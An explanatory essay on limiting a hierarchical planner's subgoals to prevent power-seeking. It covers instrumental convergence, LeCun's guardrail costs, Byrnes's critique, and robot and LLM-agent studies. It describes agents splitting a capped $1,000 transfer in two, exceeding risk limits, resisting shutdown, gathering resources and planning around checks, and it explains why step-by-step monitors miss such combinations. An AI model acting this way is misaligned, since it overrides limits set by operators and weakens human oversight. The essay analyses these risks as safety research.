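# Restricting the subgoals of a hierarchical planner to prevent power-seeking

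## What is being restricted, and why might that make a planner safer?

A hierarchical planner is an agent that divides a long task into intermediate results, called subgoals, and leaves the work of reaching each one to a lower level. Engineers build robots this way, and many agents based on language models also have one component that writes a plan and another that carries it out. One proposed safety measure is for designers to limit which subgoals the planner can set, so that it cannot set subgoals such as getting more money, getting more computers or disabling its off switch.

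Restricting a planner's subgoals is meant to prevent power-seeking. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. An agent seeks power when it gathers resources, influence or protection against shutdown because these help with whatever task it has.

### A robot with two levels

Suppose a household robot has to clear up after dinner. The state, s, is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as where each plate is, how the robot's arm is bent, how much charge the battery holds, who is in the room, and whether the back door is locked. At each step the robot takes an action, which is a command to its motors, and the state changes. A reward, r, is a number that scores each step. The designers might give one point for every dish that reaches the dishwasher intact and take away fifty for every dish that breaks. A policy is a rule that picks an action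 in each state. The robot looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T), where the horizon, T, is the number of steps counted.

If the robot issues ten motor commands a second, an hour of clearing up takes 36,000 of them, and no search can compare more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A two-level agent shortens the planning problem. Every k steps, the high-level planner reads the state and outputs a subgoal, g, such as "blue plate in the lower rack". The low-level controller then issues motor commands for the next k steps to achieve it. With k = 300, or half a minute, the planner makes 120 decisions in the hour. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning (the training of layered agents by reward), compares this to writing software in a high-level language,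 where the programmer gives up fine control of the machine but can finish projects that would otherwise be too large.

The two levels work for different rewards. The planner collects the reward of the task, summed over each stretch of k steps, and tries to maximise the total over the whole horizon. The controller earns nothing for clean dishes. Its reward depends only on how close it has come to the current subgoal:

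controller's reward = −distance(φ(s), g)

The goal map, φ, is a function that turns a full state of the world into a point in the goal space, G, which is the set of all subgoals the planner can output. Usually φ drops detail. For the clearing-up robot, it might keep only the positions of the robot and of each dish. The planner could then output "blue plate in the lower rack" as a subgoal, but not "battery full" or "back door locked", because φ discards the battery's charge and the state of the door.

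A planner built on a language model may write its subgoal as a sentence instead of coordinates and pass it to the controller, which is usually called the executor in such agents. Other systems learn the goal space from data, so a subgoal is a list of numbers, called a latent goal, that can't readily be translated into words.

### Why many tasks favour the same subgoals

Suppose the designers give the robot a different task: watering plants, guarding the house, or running experiments on solar cells. These final goals have little in common, yet some intermediate results help with all of them. A robot does each job better with a charged battery, access to more rooms, more money, and nobody about to switch it off or reassign it. A subgoal that helps with many different final goals is called a convergent subgoal, and the tendency of final goals to share such subgoals is called instrumental convergence.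 Writers usually cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this argument. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to stay alive, to gain resources and control over its situation, and to prevent others from changing what it wants. He borrows the line "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", about a robot on an errand, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

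The argument assumes only that the agent compares plans by their results. The agent doesn't need malice or a reward for survival. The argument holds other things being equal, so there are exceptions. For example, a robot whose task is to shut itself down at nine o'clock gains nothing from staying on at ten. Later theorems on power-seeking give conditions under which most reward functions favour keeping options open, but the informal argument is enough to show where power-seeking would start in a two-level agent.

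Power-seeking would start with the planner, because convergent subgoals take effort now and bring benefits later. Suppose a robot needs ten minutes to obtain a key to the supply cupboard, and the key then saves one minute on every chore. Getting the key would lose the robot five minutes over an evening of five chores, but save it 990 minutes over a year of a thousand chores. A planner that adds up reward over the evening will therefore ignore the key, while a planner with a horizon of a year will get it. The controller has no such incentive on either horizon, because its score depends on how near the plate is to the rack during the next thirty seconds. The key does not affect that score unless the planner has made the key the subgoal. In this idealised picture, every long-term scheme has to pass through the planner's output, so that output is a natural place to apply a restriction.

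### Three restrictions

The tightest restriction is an approved list, or whitelist. The designers fix a finite set of subgoals or skills, and the planner must choose from it. The robot's list might have a dozen entries, such as "load a dish", "wipe the table" and "return to the charging dock".

With a compressed goal space, the planner can still output any point in G, but G is small because the goal map φ discards whatever the designers want to exclude from subgoals. The designers can choose by hand what φ keeps or let the system learn it, as in H-JEPA, the learned hierarchy of world models that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed.

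A reachability constraint allows only subgoals that the controller can attain from the current state within k steps. If k steps cover half a minute, "plate in the rack" is allowed but "own the building" is not, however the planner phrases it.

### The case for restricting the planner

The main advantage of restricting subgoals is that it does not depend on getting the reward right. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the robot its point whenever a dish enters the dishwasher, clean or dirty. A capable planner with a long horizon could find that the best plan is to order crates of plates, cycle them through the machine for years, and keep people from interfering. If the list of allowed subgoals has no entry for buying things, the robot cannot order the crates. This holds whether the reason for buying plates is a faulty reward, a quirk of training or a correct inference that plates are useful,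 so nobody has to detect the reason. No amount of reward would make the purchase available, because the planner has no score for a subgoal outside the goal space. The robot may still cycle the plates it already has, which the list does not prevent, but the problem stays within the kitchen.

Restriction also leaves less for people to check. A supervisor cannot read 36,000 motor commands but could read 120 subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues describe a navigating robot whose joint forces mean nothing to an observer, while a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is easy to follow and correct. They suggest that hierarchical agents could therefore offer an interpretable interface for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. An approved list of subgoals makes checking easier still, because the designers can examine every entry before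 they switch the robot on. This advantage mostly disappears with a learned goal space, because a latent goal, though short, is as hard to interpret as a joint force.

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument about inspection. An agent that plans explicitly, by running candidate plans through a predictive model, leaves a record of what it expects to happen. A separate check could then reject any plan that passes through a catastrophic state before the agent takes the first step. The essay concedes that a powerful enough agent might learn to model the check and plan around it. It also warns that the components may not stay separate. If engineers train the whole system together, the predictive model could begin to pick actions by itself, and someone reading the official plan would miss that. Commenters disagreed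 about how much, if at all, separating the components helps. One thought that reading such a system's internals might be nearly impossible, but that it would be even harder in other designs.

Restricting the goal space also preserves the planner's foresight, because it leaves unchanged the world model, the component that predicts what will follow from an action. The planner can still look a year ahead when it chooses between wiping the table and mopping the floor. Cruder ways to prevent long-term schemes, such as shortening the planner's horizon or degrading its world model, would remove the incentive to fetch the cupboard key, but the planner could then no longer foresee that a wet floor will be a hazard when the children come home. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun on why foresight matters, reporting his view that producing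 actions without being able to predict their consequences is a bad method and "might be dangerous".

Long-range prediction also suits a planner that uses coarse subgoals. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss how each higher level of a hierarchical model drops some detail about the level below and can therefore predict further ahead. Klissarov and colleagues add that a model that jumps from subgoal to subgoal covers the same stretch of time in fewer predictions, so fewer errors accumulate. The robot needs 120 predictions to predict the whole hour, while a step-by-step model needs 36,000 and feeds the error from each one into the next.

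Restricting a planner's subgoals can limit what it achieves. The best possible policy can always be written in single actions, so a hierarchy never raises the ceiling on an agent's performance, and a fixed set of skills can lower it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot from learning the motion again, but a robot that can only call this skill can't open a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. The value an agent loses by acting only through its goal space, compared with choosing freely, is its suboptimality. Designers who restrict a planner for safety accept some of this loss on purpose, and they would like the restriction to exclude dangerous plans rather than useful ones such as freeing a stuck door.

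### LeCun's guardrails

The best-known proposal similar to subgoal restriction is "objective-driven AI", from LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. It also involves a hierarchical planner with a long-range world model and built-in limits, but it puts the limits in a different place.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that acts by search. A perception module estimates the current state. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module assigns each predicted state a number. The actor then revises the sequence until it finds one with a low total cost, carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again. The cost of a state has two parts:

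C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers write and learning must not change. LeCun insists on this to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". TC is a trainable critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic costs. Each is a weighted sum of simpler terms, and another module, the configurator, sets the weights for the task. Meta AI's summary of the paper, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans*, lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things that raise the intrinsic cost.

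Two-level planning follows the same pattern as the household robot, except that the lower level minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. The upper level searches for a sequence of abstract "actions", which in LeCun's 2022 design are conditions for the lower level to satisfy. A cost term measures how far the lower level's predicted state is from meeting the condition, and the lower level looks for motor commands that reduce it.

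In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) separates a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail objectives, which are immutable and meant to ensure safety. The slides give the example of a trip from New York University to Paris. The upper level tries to reduce the distance to Paris and settles on getting to the airport. Distance to the airport then becomes the objective of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Guardrail costs apply at both levels and to every predicted state along the way, not only to the destination. LeCun presents such systems as safe by design rather than by fine-tuning, in contrast to today's language models. According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, LeCun called language models intrinsically unsafe in a May 2026 podcast.

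A smaller goal space removes a bad plan from the planner's options, whereas a guardrail only adds to the plan's cost. Suppose a household robot is carrying a kitchen knife and a child stands in the way. Waiting has a task cost of 4 and no guardrail cost. Pushing past has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 5, for a total of 6, so the robot waits. If guests are due and the task cost of waiting rises to 9, the robot pushes past. The designers can make the guardrail's weight so large that no task could outweigh it, which makes it work as a prohibition, but the 2022 equations describe weighted sums, and the 2024 slides describe a search that minimises the objectives together.

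Guardrails have the advantage of restricting how the controller moves as well as which subgoals the planner sets. A list that contains "put the knife in the drawer" doesn't restrict the path the knife takes to get there.

Unlike advocates of an approved list of subgoals, LeCun argues in his 2022 paper that a planner should learn its own vocabulary of intermediate actions. He notes that most existing methods of hierarchical planning need a predefined one. He leaves open how the system would learn to break a task into subgoals, and calls the configurator, the module responsible, the most mysterious part of the proposal. His one remark about protecting the guardrails from the configurator is that it should adjust the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, because complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives, including the safety terms, hard to control. Since the system would learn its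 own subgoals, the guardrails would have to work for whatever subgoals it invented.

LeCun has kept to the proposal since. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton argued that AI systems need something like maternal instincts, and LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of objective-driven AI. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* reports that his post called for hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives that people give them, subject to guardrails. The two guardrails that LeCun considers essential are submission to humans and empathy. Many simple ones would sit beneath them, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity* quotes two examples, rules against running people over and against swinging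 an arm near people, especially when holding a kitchen knife. The published mechanism is still a cost rather than a limit on the available actions, although the word "can" suggests such a limit.

### Who writes the costs?

Byrnes accepts much of this architecture but objects that its safety depends on the intrinsic cost, which nobody knows how to write. The 2022 paper's examples of what this cost might contain include hunger, pain and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that each gives the agent a reason to seek power. For a robot, hunger means a low battery. If the robot predicts that people might decline to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them, or lower it further by arranging to recharge without anyone's permission. Similarly, an agent that avoids pain has a reason to gain control over people who might cause it, and a curious agent has a reason to escape people who might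 leave it with nothing new to explore.

Byrnes thinks deleting the three terms would not help much. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and even a harmless objective, such as designing a better solar cell, leads to the same convergent subgoals. Treating the system kindly would not solve the problem either. People who return kindness have motives besides hunger and pain, such as friendship and respect for norms, and someone would have to build those into the system.

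LeCun does propose to build them in, through terms for empathy and for enjoying human company. The paper describes these terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes constructs a version to test. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the scores. The designers then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The network would plausibly predict very high scores for a room of people strapped to beds on a morphine drip, delirious and full of thanks.

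Byrnes traces this failure to generalisation. The frozen network has to judge scenes unlike any that people scored, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Search makes both problems worse, because a planner that compares a huge variety of plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost will tend to choose plans whose cost has been underestimated. Byrnes says the reconstruction is a guess at what LeCun intends. A better scoring scheme might avoid the morphine example, but the search would still favour such plans. Even if the cost is frozen, the meaning of its input can drift, because the input comes from a perception module and a world model that continue to learn.

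LeCun addresses the general problem of alignment in his Harvard slides, where he proposes trial and error and tests in sandboxes, closed environments where a failure does no damage. He adds that societies already have practice in designing objectives for humans and for superhuman entities: "It's called law making." He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and says that people will design the systems' goals and guardrails. In the *Daedalus* conversation, he expects scientists to direct AI systems much as a supervisor directs doctoral students, and to remain in charge even when the systems are better at research.

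The point about domination does not answer the argument from convergent subgoals, which does not assume a desire to dominate. A robot could keep people away from its off switch just to finish the dishes. The analogy with law has some force, since legislators constrain companies and states without a complete theory of human values. But laws apply to people who mostly have the motives that Byrnes says nobody can yet write down. Courts can also interpret a badly drafted statute, whereas a search procedure minimizes a badly drafted cost exactly as written.

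The stronger reply is that engineers can find the right costs by trial and error. The LessWrong essay reaches a similar position from safety research. It argues that the behaviour of such a system will emerge from the interaction of its parts in ways nobody can predict from the design, so the useful work will resemble testing self-driving cars. But testing finds only the faults that appear in a test, and an agent that gains from power only over a long horizon, or only once people depend on it, may show none. The problems to solve in LeCun's Harvard slides include how to learn cost modules and how to prevent bad plans where the world model is uncertain. The two sides are therefore closer than their tone suggests on whether anyone knows which costs to write. They disagree about whether engineers will find out in time by building the system.

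### What a restriction leaves unchanged

A smaller goal space looks attractive because designers only have to leave out certain subgoals, which is easier than expressing human welfare as a formula. The planner also searches fewer options, so it has fewer chances to run into an error. For example, a planner that can only load dishes and wipe tables will never evaluate the morphine ward.

The planner nevertheless goes on choosing as it did before. Write V(s, g) for the total reward the planner expects if it asks for g in state s and afterwards does as well as its remaining options allow. Let G′ be the restricted goal space, c a guardrail cost and w its weight. The three designs are then:

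| Design | What the planner does in state s |
|---|---|
| No limit | picks the g in G with the highest V(s, g) |
| Guardrail | picks the g in G with the highest V(s, g) − w·c(s, g) |
| Restricted goal space | picks the g in G′ with the highest V(s, g) |

The guardrail changes the quantity that the planner maximises, while the restriction changes only the set of subgoals it can choose from. If staying switched on raises the total reward, it raises V in the bottom row as much as in the top one, and the planner will prefer whichever permitted subgoals keep the robot running. For example, "Close the kitchen door" may look harmless on a list of permitted subgoals, but it could also delay the person who is coming to turn the robot off.

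The effects of a list of permitted subgoals are harder to predict when the planner can combine them in sequence. A dozen subgoals and 120 decisions allow 12¹²⁰ different plans, too many for a designer to examine one by one. The closure of the goal space is the set of all states that some sequence of permitted subgoals can reach, and it can be far larger than the list suggests. A restriction controls what the planner can output at each decision. Whether it also keeps the agent away from power depends on which states are in the closure, because the objective still rewards the planner for finding power.

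## What can a planner still do with a fixed list of approved subgoals?

Some robots already work from a fixed list of approved subgoals. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chose from a fixed list of skills for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Without the list, the model might propose steps the robot couldn't carry out, such as going to a nearby store to buy an apple when asked to bring someone one, or using a vacuum cleaner the kitchen doesn't have when asked about a spilled drink.

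In SayCan the language model never writes its own next step. Every skill on the list has a short description, such as "pick up the sponge", and the system gives each skill a score:

score(skill) = P(useful next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(success | current state)

The first probability comes from the language model and measures how well the skill's description continues the plan. The second estimates whether the robot could carry out the skill from where it is now. For picking things up, this estimate comes from a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, and the system adds that skill to the plan and scores the skills again. This repeats until "done" gets the highest score.

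Suppose someone reports a spill and there is no sponge in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.4 and "find a sponge" 0.3. But the robot has perhaps a 0.05 chance of picking up a sponge it can't see, and a 0.9 chance of finding one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each subgoal gives scores of 0.02 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions on a robot in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Some instructions needed ten or more skills in a row. The researchers had 551 skills available but planned with a few reliable families, including "find [object]", "pick up [object]", "go to [location]" and "put down [object]". The robot could use these to fetch a snack, throw away a can or restock a counter with chips.

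The researchers used the list to keep plans feasible and did not test it as a safety measure. They say the range and quality of the skills are what most limit the system, and they show that developers can easily add more. To let the robot use drawers, they added skills for going to, opening and closing a drawer, along with success estimates and an example in the prompt. A longer list makes a more useful robot, so designers who use a list for safety would be under constant pressure to lengthen it.

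In a newer robot planner, SPARK, the language model writes the whole plan at once. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a behaviour tree, a nested set of steps that can run in order, run in parallel or serve as fallbacks. Each step names a skill, which is a Python function the developers have registered, and fills in its settings. Five skills are basic motions: move to an object, move by a given distance, grasp, release and wait. More than thirty others perform tasks such as opening a drawer or scrubbing a surface.

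SayCan and SPARK apply their lists at different points. SayCan's language model only ranks the subgoals on its list, so no other subgoal can appear in a plan. SPARK's language model can write any skill name, and the program that runs the plan in simulation skips any that aren't on the list. Neither system runs an unlisted skill, but SPARK still runs the rest of the plan after skipping one. If the skipped step was meant to check that nobody was standing nearby, the robot would carry on without checking.

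### How a short list produces many plans

Suppose the designers approve 20 subgoals and the planner makes plans of 10 steps. It has 20 choices at each step, so the number of possible plans is

20 × 20 × … × 20 = 20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

or about ten trillion. A person who checked one plan per second, day and night, would need about 325,000 years. The number also grows quickly when the list does. Adding a 21st entry creates more than six trillion new ten-step plans, so a designer who reviews the new entry by itself has looked at very little of what it makes possible.

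This count exaggerates the variety of outcomes. Many of the plans are impossible, such as those in which the robot puts down a cup it never picked up. Many others lead to the same result, since it rarely matters which of two plates the robot loads first. Safety depends on the closure of the list, which can be harmless even when the number of plans is huge. Suppose each of the 20 entries toggles a different lamp. There are still 20¹⁰ plans of ten steps, but they can produce at most 2²⁰ (about a million) lamp patterns, and none of these gives the robot money or a way to avoid shutdown.

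A much shorter list can be more dangerous. With two entries, "roll forward ten centimetres" and "turn left ten degrees", a robot can reach almost any spot on an open floor, including the one in front of its own off switch. The counting argument therefore shows only that there are too many plans to inspect one at a time. Whether any of them is dangerous depends on what the entries do.

### One entry, many subgoals

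The number of entries understates how many subgoals a list allows when an entry has blanks for the planner to fill in. "Move [object] to [place]" is one entry, but in a kitchen with 15 objects and 5 places, the numbers in SayCan's tests, it covers 75 subgoals. There are 75¹⁰, or more than 10¹⁸, possible plans of ten such moves.

Blanks that take numbers add far more subgoals. SPARK's "move by a given distance" has three, one for the distance along each axis. If the planner could choose any whole number of centimetres up to half a metre in either direction, this one entry would cover 101³ subgoals, about a million. SPARK's language model sets such numbers itself, including how hard to grip, how hard to scrub and how far to tilt a container when pouring.

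Designers can limit what goes into a blank. When SPARK's language model names an object, the system matches the name to something the cameras have detected or prompts the model for another, so the planner can't send the arm towards an undetected object. On the real robots, the control software also limits the gripper to 2 cm of movement per control step, whatever the plan specifies. This cap slows the arm without restricting where it ends up, since the gripper can still travel a metre in fifty steps.

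Blanks that take text are the hardest to limit. "Send [message] to [contact]" allows any request, promise or threat that fits in a message. "Run [command]" allows anything the computer can do, so a list that includes it hardly restricts the planner.

Blanks can also let convergent subgoals onto a list without anyone approving them. The household robot described earlier would benefit, over a year of chores, from having the key to the supply cupboard. Its designers would probably reject an entry called "obtain the cupboard key". But if they approve "move [object] to [place]" so that the robot can tidy up, the planner can get the robot the key by outputting "move the cupboard key to the charging dock".

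### What five basic motions can do

Designers might hope to avoid these problems by keeping the list very short. Grant and colleagues measured how much a robot can do with a short list, although they were studying performance, not safety. They ran SPARK on the same 600 simulated tabletop trials twice, once with its full library of skills and once with only the five basic motions. Of these trials, 520 were pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. With only the basic motions, SPARK did worse in a group of tasks that includes opening drawers, pushing objects and turning knobs.

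| Skills available | Pick-and-place successes (of 520) | Other successes (of 80) | All (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full library | 415 | 49 | 464 |
| Five basic motions | 423 | 1 | 424 |

Restricting the robot to the short list of five motions lowered its overall success rate by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 13.5), which is a direct measurement of suboptimality. On pick-and-place tasks, the robot did as well with the short list as with the whole library. It had eight more successes with the short list, but that is too few to show that the short list was better. On the other tasks, the robot failed almost every time with the short list.

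A smaller experiment helps explain the difference. The researchers deleted the "stack" skill from the list and asked the robot to put one block on top of another. The planner built the skill from those that remained: move to the first block, grasp it, lift it, move above the second block, release it. This worked in all ten trials. They then deleted the scrubbing skill and asked the robot to wipe a table. The planner combined small movements into a sensible back-and-forth path, but it failed in all 20 trials, compared with a 57% success rate with the scrubbing skill. Wiping requires the robot to feel how hard it is pressing and notice which patches are still dirty, and it can't do either while following a fixed sequence of basic motions.

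Deleting a subgoal from the list prevents an outcome only if the planner can't combine the remaining subgoals to produce it. Deleting the dangerous subgoals may therefore not make the list safe. If a designer deleted "stack" because a tall pile of crates could block a doorway, the robot could still stack crates by combining other subgoals.

The experiment doesn't show that a short list is dangerous, because the tasks were harmless, each lasted only a few steps, and nothing on the table would have helped the robot with a later task, so it had no opportunity to seek power. Some deletions did work, since the robot almost completely lost the ability to use drawers and knobs. The implications for power-seeking depend on whether its typical steps are more like stacking or wiping. For an agent that works through software, they are probably more like stacking. Opening an account, copying a file and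 paying for a server need no sense of touch, and each breaks down into small operations that an ordinary office assistant also needs.

### Two transfers of $1,000

Money is the standard example of a resource that helps with almost any goal, and capping each payment is an obvious way to make "transfer [amount] to [account]" suitable for an approved list. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested how language models behave under such a cap, using a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The written policy also banned splitting a larger payment into smaller ones to get around the limit.

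The researchers wrote 250 requests, 50 of each of five kinds, ranging from plain ones to ones that described the payment as an internal adjustment or an emergency. They gave each request to two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in three set-ups, making 1,500 runs in total. In the first set-up, the model could only reply in text. In the second, it had a working transfer tool, and the bank recorded prohibited transfers but let them go through. In the third, the bank blocked them. The table gives the share of runs with a tool in which the model made or attempted a prohibited transfer.

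| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Described as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the policy. Mistral 7B did so in 18% of its replies to two kinds of request and 2% of its replies to a third, so the abstract's statement that both models complied perfectly in text is true only of Llama.

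One example shows how the limit fails as a restriction on subgoals. The model was asked to send $2,000 to another account as an internal correction, and the request stated the $1,000 limit. When the model could respond only in text, it refused. When it had the tool and nothing blocked it, it said it would make two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. Each transfer was within the limit, but together they moved the full amount the limit was meant to stop. With blocking, the model tried to send the $2,000 in a single transfer, which the bank stopped.

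The percentages in the table include single transfers above the limit, so they do not measure how often models combine permitted steps. A real approved list would easily block those transfers, since the software could refuse any amount over $1,000. Yu and colleagues report splitting in several instances but give no separate rate for it. The agents were carrying out a user's request and gained nothing for themselves, so this was not power-seeking. The example shows only that a model may find such a combination without being prompted to.

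Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and some newer models are better at following rules. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models, some of them much more recent, on simulated economic tasks. Across all cases with a fixed numerical rule, GLM-5 broke the rule in 2.7% of its actions and GPT-5.4 in 3.5%. In one task, the model managed investments and had a limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. When it had a target for returns and nobody mentioned breaking the limit, two of the eight models exceeded it 92% and 94% of the time, and two more did so over 30% of the time. When a user openly asked for a breach, all eight refused every time. The models were again able to exceed the limit, so the result is better evidence about the motive for getting around a restriction than about combinations of approved subgoals. The motive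 came from the task itself, as the argument from convergent subgoals would predict.

Software can enforce a limit instead of leaving it to the model's judgement. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an operator asked for a $1,200 refund, but the agent's role allowed at most $500 per refund. The agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, the agent paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With the limit built in, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine of those 60 trials the agent made a mistake that the limit allowed, by issuing a partial refund that the customer had not agreed to.

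The evidence on the newest models is about mistakes, not evasion. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave banking tasks to Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again in a separate step. Each step looked reasonable by itself. All four models made this mistake in at least five of their eight attempts, so even strong models often fail to add up the effects of their own permitted actions.

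None of these studies repeats the test of deliberate splitting on a frontier model. The newer results suggest that the best models would break a stated rule much less often than Llama 3.1 did. But restricting a planner was supposed to work even when the planner's objective is wrong. If a list is safe only because a well-behaved model doesn't combine the entries, the list itself adds little safety.

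### Reviewing the list entry by entry

People can at least read the list. SPARK's developers did something close to this. They had an AI coding tool write the skills, reviewed the code themselves before adding it to the registry, and changed nothing during the tests. A careful person can read thirty or forty functions but can't read the weights of a neural network in the same way. A review would catch an entry that is dangerous by itself, such as "switch off the camera", and a parameter without a limit, such as a transfer amount with no maximum.

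Such a review can also establish some facts about whole plans. If no entry touches the bank account, then no sequence of entries touches it, however long the plan. The same reasoning works for any property that every entry leaves unchanged, but it fails once an entry is allowed to change the property a little. If each transfer moves at most $1,000, the reviewer can conclude only that ten transfers move at most $10,000. The harm depends on the total amount moved, and the entry doesn't specify how many times the planner will use it.

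Harm can also depend on the state left by earlier steps. *MADRA* (2025), a paper on household robots, lists pairs of similar instructions, one safe and one unsafe. Putting a mug in the microwave and starting it is fine, but doing the same with a can of soda risks an explosion. A kitchen robot needs both "put [object] in the microwave" and "start the microwave" to heat food, and a reviewer who reads them separately has no reason to reject either.

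Language models are better at judging single steps than at producing safe plans. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether a single action was safe in a described household scene. The best models were right more than 90% of the time. They then asked for complete plans in scenes with about twelve hazards each, such as a metal knife lying on a plate that was due to go in the microwave. Gemini 3 Pro produced a safe and successful plan 78% of the time, and every other model was below 65%. Part of the drop must come from the tasks being harder to complete at all, so the gap doesn't only measure how well the models notice dangerous combinations, but it does show that accuracy on single actions is weak evidence that a model's plans will be safe.

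People have similar trouble when they approve an agent's actions one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, but several steps earlier the agent filled it with the raw invoices. In a study with 80 volunteers, reviewers who saw only a short description of the next action approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the history and the user's original instruction approved roughly a quarter to a third. Someone reviewing a list of approved subgoals has even less information than the first group, because no plan exists yet when the list is written.

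Some violations don't show up even in the full record of a single run. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers different slots depending on whether a meeting is a confidential interview, it leaks the secret, even though every slot it offers really is free. To see the leak, someone has to compare the assistant's offers in two weeks that differ only in the reason for the meeting. They prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. The result is about information, not power, but it means that even a very clever reviewer of single steps can't catch every violation without raising false alarms.

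Such a review would probably miss power-seeking, because power usually accumulates. One spare key, one extra login or one favour owed by a colleague is harmless, and a useful assistant may need each of them for a legitimate task, but an agent that collects and keeps them all is a problem. For money, the designers could cap the running total, for example with a daily limit on transfers, because they knew which quantity to add up. That rule would have stopped the second $1,000. A planner could gain influence through access, information and other people's reliance on it without exceeding any such cap, and testing every combination for safety is impractical when 20 entries already allow ten trillion plans.

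## What does a compressed goal space leave unspecified?

In a compressed goal space, the planner can't set subgoals to change or preserve anything the goal map φ discards. If φ drops the state of the back door, the household robot's planner can't set a subgoal that the door be unlocked, but it also can't set one that the door stay locked.

### One goal, many states

Suppose φ keeps only the robot's position on the kitchen floor, as two coordinates in metres. The planner outputs the goal g = (3, 2), a spot beside the sink. This goal covers every state of the kitchen in which the robot stands on that spot:

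{s : φ(s) = (3, 2)}

In one of these states the kitchen is as the robot found it, and in another there is a broken vase on the floor. If ten objects in the room can each be standing or knocked over, the goal covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements of them.

The controller may end in any of these states, because its reward, −distance(φ(s), g), is zero in all of them. It loses reward at every step it spends away from the sink, so it may earn more by knocking over a stool in its way than by going around it. The goal also doesn't specify the route, so a controller can behave unsafely on the way to a safe subgoal.

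The planner can also exploit what the goal leaves out. Its reward estimate, V(s, g), includes reward from effects that g doesn't describe. Suppose the robot always bumps the back door's latch open when it drives to a certain corner, and an open door leads to more reward. The planner will learn to choose that corner. Removing the door from φ prevents the planner from setting an open door as a goal, but it can still get the door open by sending the robot to the corner.

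Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated four-legged robot several tasks that required moving things, such as pushing a large block aside to reach a point behind it, or pushing a block into a chasm and walking across on top. One version of the planner could output only x–y positions for the robot, so none of its goals described the block. This barely limited the planner, because it could move a block by choosing positions that took the robot into it. The researchers used this version as the standard for learned goal spaces, and only their own learned space came close on the harder tasks. The tasks test only whether a planner can change things that its goals can't describe. They don't test power-seeking, because moving a block gave the robot no lasting advantage.

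### How H-JEPA passes subgoals down

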